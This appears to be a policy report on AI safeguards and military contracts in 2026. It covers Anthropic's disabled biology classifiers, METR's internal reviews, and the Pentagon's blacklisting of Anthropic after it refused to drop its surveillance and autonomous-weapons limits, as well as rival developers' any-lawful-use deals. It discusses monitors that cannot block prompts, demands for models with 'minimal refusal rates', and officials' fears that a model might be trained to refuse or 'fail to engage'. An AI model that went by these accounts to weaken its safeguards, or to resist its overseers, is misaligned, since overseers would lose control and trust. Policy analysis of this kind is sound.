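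According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. Outside firms had vetted these users, often with checks too weak to stop even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for. A software setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the classifiers' blocking and the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody saw any alerts.

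After finding the problem, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 reread everything the contractors had written, which flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that staff read those 62, along with a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly worrying misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had a dual use.

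That is reassuring, though it depends on one Claude model having recognised dangerous biology among 133 million exchanges. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about, and it raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

The report also describes a breach in April 2026, when contractors at a data-labelling firm got a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. They could use it for two weeks. Anthropic shut off their access within 90 minutes of hearing about the breach, but it heard from somebody outside the company.

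Commercial pressure doesn't seem to have caused either failure. No customer had asked for the classifiers to be off, and Anthropic gained nothing obvious from it. But for eleven months Anthropic could have said in good faith that its models had biology safeguards, and a researcher testing the public version of Claude would have agreed. The public knows the classifiers were off only because Anthropic checked and published what it found, so a developer that checked less carefully would appear to have a better record.

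### An evaluator inside Anthropic

Outsiders can check more with access to a company's internal data than they can with a survey. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026, on different terms each time.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR published two versions of the review in May, and the later one took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. An outsider could therefore read the argument behind a safety claim, find it too weak, and apparently get the company to revise it.

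METR had less material for its October review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any passage from it but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

The November review went much further. METR examined whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research enough to cross the threshold in the company's safety framework. It spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its researchers. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't believe the threshold had been crossed, but METR found it plausible that it had.

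METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The estimate covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. METR's staff disagreed about some of the evidence.

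Readers can't check much of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Without that right, readers could mistake a heavily edited review for a complete one.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted they made METR's work harder to check, but said explaining what drove the acceleration would help other developers go faster, and that the information was "commercially sensitive". Both reasons are plausible, and both favor redaction, so an outsider can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much to protect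 its business.

METR is independent in some important respects. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give it the access to their models and free use of them that it needs for its research. It had access inside Anthropic only because the company invited it, and Anthropic could decline to do so again. METR still published an unwelcome finding shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, which is good evidence that these ties did not silence it.

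The review may have influenced Anthropic's announcement five days later that it had met the threshold, although McCandlish had already said the company's own analysis was coming.

### Models that outsiders can't use

None of these methods covers the models that developers supply to governments for classified work. Anthropic's models for this work are meant to refuse less often, so testing the public Claude for refusals can't show how they would respond to the same request. An outside researcher can't open an account on a classified network, and the developer may not be allowed to describe what its product does there. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the speed of research, and its findings don't cover government use.

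The developer may not know much either. AI-assisted targeting played a prominent part in the US military campaign against Iran in 2026. As the Future of Life Institute recounts, reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used Claude, and that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

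If Amodei didn't know how the military had used the model, he must have been relying on a general understanding that people make the final decisions. That understanding may well be correct, but a person can approve a target after careful thought or after a glance at a screen, and Anthropic would need the military's records to tell which had happened.

The index's reviewers also had no way to see what the model had been asked to do, so they relied on Anthropic's published rules and on press reports. One praised the rules as "good hard red lines" on matters such as domestic surveillance, while the panel also criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", citing its reported link to the strike. A government tester with a security clearance could put the same dangerous requests to the classified models, but the government would probably decide whether anyone else saw the results.

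## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use of Claude, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic refused, and the government then told its agencies to stop using Claude and declared the company a risk to national security. The lawsuits that followed made many of Anthropic's private terms public.

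### The contract and its limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account, and the facts it sets out were mostly undisputed.

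By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed many uses that it forbade its ordinary customers, including foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In 2024 Anthropic had said that its exceptions for government agencies did not lift the ban on malicious hacking, so it seems to have loosened that limit for the military before any public dispute. Its terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

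Those two limits were purely contractual. Once Claude Gov was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitor scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block them, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026) describes stronger safeguards, including classifiers that could refuse requests, but in court the government did not dispute Anthropic's description of more limited ones. If Pentagon staff had broken either limit, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from someone else.

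At first, the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the limits were in force.

### From the demand to the blacklist

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic must remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". This standard, often called "any lawful use", lets the buyer use a model for anything the law permits, even if the seller's policy forbids it. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (whom the administration calls the secretary of war), ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Hegseth wrote in his memo that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", according to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic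 dispute reflects governance failures*.

Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. Starting in December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

The tension grew after US forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official says that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about the raid in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic flatly denied this. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the appeals court press reports saying that it had raised concerns with Palantir. Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic had no objection to the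 use of Claude in the raid.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from certain government work on security grounds. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. That second threat treated Claude as essential, which is hard to reconcile with excluding it as a security risk.

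Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". He said the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit, according to Fortune (2026). That week Anthropic also withdrew most of its promise to pause. *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic Over Mass Surveillance* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee, linked the withdrawal to Hegseth's pressure, although the promise was unrelated to either limit.

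By then the disagreement may have been quite narrow. According to thezvi, the Pentagon wanted to promise human oversight of AI systems "as appropriate", which Anthropic's lawyers considered a loophole. Anthropic offered to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) as long as it didn't have to help analyse large amounts of public and third-party data about Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on that analysis. If that's right, the Pentagon wanted at least one specific use that Anthropic wouldn't allow. But thezvi sides with Anthropic and relied partly on private sources, which he warned could be wrong.

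On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then ordered the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

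The formal designation followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon told its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government had never before publicly designated an American company under these laws. The letter to Anthropic was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, as Amodei pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). On the day the letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

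### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued that a supplier had no right to add its own rules to those made by Congress. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case. OpenAI makes a similar argument about accountability in its principles.

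The official who spoke to Axios also raised a practical objection, saying that both limits had considerable grey area and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate every use with a company. Michael told the California court that in December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but a commander might reasonably object to having to call a software supplier for permission during an attack.

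Yet the Pentagon said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. According to Zeale, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that was true, accepting the limits would have made little practical difference to it. It probably cared about who sets the limits as a matter of principle, and it may also have defined surveillance more narrowly than Anthropic did.

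Michael's most alarming claim, made in the four-page memo that justified the designation, was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic replied that it had no access to models on Pentagon systems, and that a deployed model stays the same until the Pentagon installs a new one. The government offered no evidence against this and stopped making the claim.

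Instead it argued that Anthropic might secretly train a future version to refuse or misbehave. This argument is harder to dismiss, because developers do train models to refuse requests, and no set of tests can cover every situation in a war. But the same concern applies to any AI supplier. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version, and the Pentagon decides when to install it.

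### Anthropic's case

Amodei argued that current AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and lack the judgment of professional troops (Fortune, 2026). But he didn't rule out such weapons permanently, and wrote in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that they "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic could therefore drop this limit without contradicting itself once it thought its models were good enough.

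A developer is worth listening to on reliability because it knows how its models fail. The Pentagon requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons, but Rosen points out that this rule is an internal directive and not a statute, so the Pentagon could rewrite it. Under an any-lawful-use contract, the Pentagon would have controlled the main safeguard.

Anthropic argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Location records, browsing histories and lists of acquaintances may each reveal little, but Amodei said AI could combine them into a comprehensive picture of any American's life, and do so for the whole population. An agency once needed many analysts to do this. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

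Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can already lawfully analyse data bought from brokers, so the Pentagon could promise to obey the law and still do what Anthropic meant by mass surveillance. Anthropic's case seems stronger on surveillance than on weapons, because more reliable models would weaken its argument about weapons but make surveillance easier.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said that, to the best of the company's knowledge, the two limits had not affected a single government mission. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so its knowledge was limited. If the statement is true, the Pentagon had lost nothing by accepting the limits, but Anthropic had also never had to refuse the military anything to keep them.

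### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. The table compares the cases, using the wording of the laws given in National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
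| Who can be a risk | "an adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's orders | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: struck the designation down | 25 September: upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Latest step | Permanent injunction against the government | Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October |

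In California, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons for calling it a growing risk. Lin also held that a law about sabotage by adversaries did not cover a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms.

The procedure was also flawed. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic.

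In March, the legal scholars Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the designation was political theatre that "will not stick". Their prediction was right in California but has so far been wrong in Washington.

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in the military's AI supply during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They found that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulating it.

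Anthropic had told the court it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the Pentagon would need new versions and could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". Because Anthropic could enforce its limits through training, they said, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. This is hard to reconcile with undisputed evidence in the California case that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits. The two are consistent only if the appeals court's reasoning concerns future versions.

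Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate", which appears in a list with sabotage, to mean deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Under the majority's reading, according to National Law Review, a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay might qualify as a supply-chain risk, because it could deny the government its product.

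The Pentagon kept trying to do business with Anthropic despite Amodei's public statements, and the courts also drew opposite conclusions from this. The appeals court thought it showed that the Pentagon objected to the refusal and not to the company's views. Lin thought it showed that officials did not really fear sabotage. Both inferences are reasonable. A contract dispute is enough to explain why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but not why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop as well. Lin was also judging the orders that reached beyond the Pentagon, while the appeals court was reviewing only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain.

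Anthropic's win in California therefore hasn't restored its Pentagon business, because the designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government "only had to win once". Newsmax notes that the government could extend the exclusion to civilian departments after a review by several agencies.

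Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not yet decided. If it refuses, Anthropic could still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

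### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the California court that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 alone if all the government's orders stayed in force. It expected revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers to fall by 50 to 100 percent. On these figures, refusing the Pentagon's terms could cost Anthropic at least ten times the value of the agreement.

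Within a week, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had stopped using Claude or ordered their staff to stop. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The estimate of billions is a forecast by Anthropic, which had every reason to show the court a large number. It also assumes that the orders would last, but Lin blocked most of them after four weeks. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic has since said the blacklisting cost it billions, but the figures in Lin's ruling are predictions. It is also unclear whether the contracts were cancelled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic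 PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon cancelled them, while the government told Lin it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

The refusal seems to have helped Anthropic with the public. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) cites figures from the analytics firm Appfigures showing that Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision. Some of the new users probably admired the company's stand, and others may have just heard of Claude for the first time. Downloads bring in little money unless users start paying.

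Anthropic later raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and the appeals court cited the rise in its value as a reason to doubt that the designation had ruined its reputation. The government made a similar argument in California, citing reports of revenue growth from April and June. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then. The growth shows that Anthropic could withstand losing the Pentagon's business, but it doesn't show that the company could have withstood the full blacklist.

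Anthropic also kept some of its government users. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. News reports said NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Before the deadline, the official who spoke to Axios had admitted that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work. Anthropic could hold out partly because the government found its product hard to replace, and a developer with a more replaceable product would have found it harder to refuse.

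### Biology and hacking

The dispute was mainly about what the military could use Claude for, so it is little evidence of whether a large buyer can get a developer to lift its limits on dangerous capabilities. The Pentagon's terms already allowed offensive hacking. Lin's account does not show the Pentagon asking Anthropic to relax its refusals on biological weapons, which US law forbids developing. A contract allowing any lawful use might still have covered defensive research on dangerous pathogens, including some research that Claude's public safeguards would block.

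The closest thing to a dispute over such refusals involved a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts, which Lin's ruling doesn't describe. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers so that the CDC could use the model for its mission, and nothing in the evidence suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

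The government nevertheless used the CDC's experience against Anthropic in court. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court cited cases in which Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved them. An ordinary safety refusal could therefore help justify excluding a supplier, even if the refusal was unrelated to the disputed terms. Future officials who want a developer to lift its limits on biology can now threaten more than taking their business elsewhere.

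### Do the two limits permit too much?

Some critics think Anthropic gave up too much before it refused. Its surveillance limit protects only Americans, so the military could use Claude to sort through the messages of millions of foreigners. Rosen notes that US surveillance of foreigners has worried allied countries since Edward Snowden's disclosures. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", according to DW, and it isn't obvious why those values shouldn't also apply to foreigners. One possible answer is that a government can use surveillance of its own citizens to stay in power. One commenter on a forum discussing Amodei's statement opposed all mass surveillance but thought many critics ignored the hard trade-offs Anthropic faced.

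The weapons limit is also narrow. It lets the military use Claude to suggest targets as long as a person makes the final decision, however quickly. Rosen writes that AI already helps generate targets and support decisions in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and that neither law nor policy has properly dealt with the harm to civilians.

More broadly, Rosen argues that contracts are a poor substitute for public rules on military AI. If Congress set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, they would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. They would also address the Pentagon's complaint that a private supplier was making the rules.

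## What terms did the other developers accept?

Between February and May 2026, eight companies agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. They accepted the any-lawful-use standard that Anthropic had refused, though OpenAI and Google both say they share Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Only a few clauses of these contracts are public. Most are OpenAI's, and they guarantee less than the company says they do.

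### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI started negotiating on a Wednesday and signed that Friday, 27 February, according to thezvi. The next day it published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI said it had kept both of Anthropic's limits and added another.

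The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons by itself, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That may exclude very little, because no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth. The standard in the Pentagon's directive is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. If it decided that a weapon could choose targets without a person, OpenAI's clause would not prevent this, but Anthropic's limit would.

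The original wording on surveillance had a similar weakness. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the laws and directives that already governed the Pentagon.

OpenAI says it relies on more than the contract's wording. It runs the models only on remote cloud servers, not on devices such as drones. It operates its own "safety stack", the classifiers and other checks around the model, and keeps engineers with security clearances involved. OpenAI says this lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, and that it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. On this basis, it claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

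If OpenAI's account is right, it has much better technical control than Anthropic had, because Anthropic could not see or block prompts on Pentagon systems. But the clauses OpenAI published do not mention its safety stack, so outsiders have to rely on the company's claim that the contract protects the stack.

The argument about the cloud is weaker. OpenAI says fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the cloud-only restriction made no difference, because such weapons would use a model in the cloud anyway. A model in a data centre could pick a target and send the target to a drone for as long as the connection held. The principles OpenAI introduced in July also don't require a person to approve each use of force, so its red line on weapons now looks narrower than it did in February.

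On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second clause extends the ban to deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI added that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement, but it published no clause saying so. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language. OpenAI says the two sides added it to the agreement, but no signed copy is public.

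### Limits set by law and limits set by the seller

A contract that only requires the Pentagon to follow existing law allows mass analysis of Americans' data that it buys from data brokers. For example, an analyst could give a model phone location records and travel bookings and ask it to list everyone in Tulsa who went to a mosque and later booked a trip to New York. Legal experts consider this lawful. Anthropic wanted to forbid this kind of analysis even where the law permits it.

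OpenAI's original clauses would probably have allowed the search. Whether the March wording allows it depends on how its terms are defined. The Tulsa example comes from Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, whom thezvi quotes. Carson imagined an "evil" Pentagon lawyer arguing that "surveillance" has its narrow meaning in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which concerns intercepting communications, so searching bought records doesn't count. A single search might not count as "tracking" or "monitoring" either, because both words suggest something that continues over time. Carson still thought that the wording, applied in good faith, would restrict the Pentagon more than current law does.

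The word "intentionally" leaves another gap. Tillipman, a scholar of government contracts, explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the ban may not cover information about Americans that the system produces as a by-product of another task. She also notes that the new clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which could make the ban depend on how the Pentagon reads those laws. If OpenAI disagreed with that reading, it could contest it only afterwards, and a ruling might take months or years.

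OpenAI says the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its own rules, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". That phrase is in OpenAI's explanation but not in the clauses it published. The contract does give a date for the directive on autonomous weapons, and thezvi accepts that the dated version might therefore continue to apply. But he reports that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's broader claim.

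A seller that runs its own classifier can block a use without first winning a legal argument. If OpenAI's safety stack blocks the Tulsa search, the analyst gets no list that day, even if the Pentagon's lawyers think the search is allowed. OpenAI's wording is looser than Anthropic's was, but OpenAI says it can enforce its terms, whereas Anthropic had little means of enforcing its own.

It is unclear whether OpenAI may use those means to block something lawful. Tillipman notes that Hegseth told the Pentagon in a January memo to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That instruction could apply to classifiers as well as contract terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our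 safety stack annoys them".

Altman's remark suggests that the Pentagon accepts OpenAI's safeguards because it wants the product. If so, the safeguards depend on OpenAI keeping its lead over its rivals. Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In September 2026 The Intercept published records from its Freedom of Information Act lawsuit against the Pentagon. One document, labelled P00003, expanded the prototype contract that OpenAI had signed in 2025. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the document required OpenAI to test and refine "mission models", which it defined as models that are designed for national security work and "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February,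 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

OpenAI says the released document was an earlier Pentagon draft whose wording it rejected, and that it has "never agreed" to such a requirement. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. The Pentagon's denial is narrower, because it would still be true if the phrase had appeared in a contract version that has since been replaced.

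The government's account also changed. The Intercept asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the "correct document", but gave no date. TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI* noted in mid-September that OpenAI had not made its full contract public. There is no sign that the Pentagon has released the correct version since.

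A clerical mistake is plausible, since a large agency can easily send out the wrong file. But OpenAI and the Pentagon both have reasons to deny the wording, and only the missing document could settle the matter. OpenAI does confirm that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

The later version of the contract, dated 27 February, has the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government blacked out everything under it. The government also blacked out a section called "System Oversight", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. That section may contain the protections OpenAI describes. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement includes all three red lines.

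Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy change, thinks "minimal refusal rates" probably means "little or no safeguards". It might also mean a model that no longer refuses routine military work. The public ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and Anthropic had advertised that its classified models refused less often. The document's visible text does not specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind or limit them to targeting or intelligence, so the phrase could in principle have covered refusals about hacking and biology too.

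### Google, xAI and the other companies

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reached a deal for classified systems in February, shortly before OpenAI did. It accepted "all lawful use", according to Nolan, but nobody has published the text. The Intercept found no oversight section in the xAI and Google documents it received. That is weak evidence about their classified work, because it was still waiting for the contracts that cover it.

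Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 April. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) says Google and a Pentagon official both confirmed it. The detailed terms come from The Information, a technology news site, as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Both sides agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control, but Google gets no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

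Google's "should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's March wording. Experts told Nolan that Google's phrase places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Even so, a Google spokesperson described the company as committed to a "consensus" against both uses, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

The Jerusalem Post reports that Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that if a safeguard stopped the government from doing something lawful, Google would have to remove it. No such right has been reported in the other seven agreements. As described, the government's right isn't limited to surveillance or weapons, so it could ask Google to relax a filter on software exploits or dangerous pathogens for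 lawful defensive research, and the public version of Gemini would show no change.

Civilian agencies may get similar terms. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing, has drafted a clause that would forbid AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

Press accounts differ on how many companies joined the classified programme because the list grew during the day. On the morning of 1 May the Pentagon named seven: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. It added Oracle hours later, bringing the total to eight, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). A Pentagon spokesperson said some were still finalising the details, so they may not all have signed.

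The eight companies don't all sell the same thing. The Pentagon's Emil Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies and said the group also included suppliers of open-source models. If the Pentagon runs an open model on its own computers, the supplier has no filter of its own to keep on.

| Company | Agreed | Permitted use | Control of safeguards | Basis for the terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
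| OpenAI | 27 February, wording added in March | "all lawful purposes" | OpenAI says it has "full discretion" | Published clauses for use and surveillance, company statement for safeguards |
| xAI (now SpaceX) | February | All lawful use | Unknown | Press reports |
| Google | 27 April | "any lawful government purpose" | Google must help adjust them on request | Press reports of the contract |
| Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle, Reflection | Announced 1 May | "lawful operational use" | Unknown | Pentagon announcement |

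In her letter, Warren asked whether all eight companies had accepted identical terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic. According to thezvi, the Pentagon had insisted that Anthropic allow analysis of bulk data about Americans. Days later, it apparently accepted a clause from OpenAI that restricts the use of bought data. Bullock said he was confused about why. The Pentagon may have objected mainly to Anthropic, or to letting a seller make the final decision, or it may read OpenAI's clause as narrowly as Carson's imaginary lawyer did.

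The agreements made Anthropic easier to replace. On 10 September, Michael said about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other suppliers, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. This included all the work on Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence system, which had used Claude. Michael also said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had led the dispute with Anthropic, which gave him a strong reason to say the replacement was going well.

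### Protests by staff and customers

Within days, the rating of OpenAI's app in Apple's App Store fell, as Scripps News reported, and some users organised a boycott. Hundreds of employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Altman admitted that the deal had been "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He then approached Michael about changing it.

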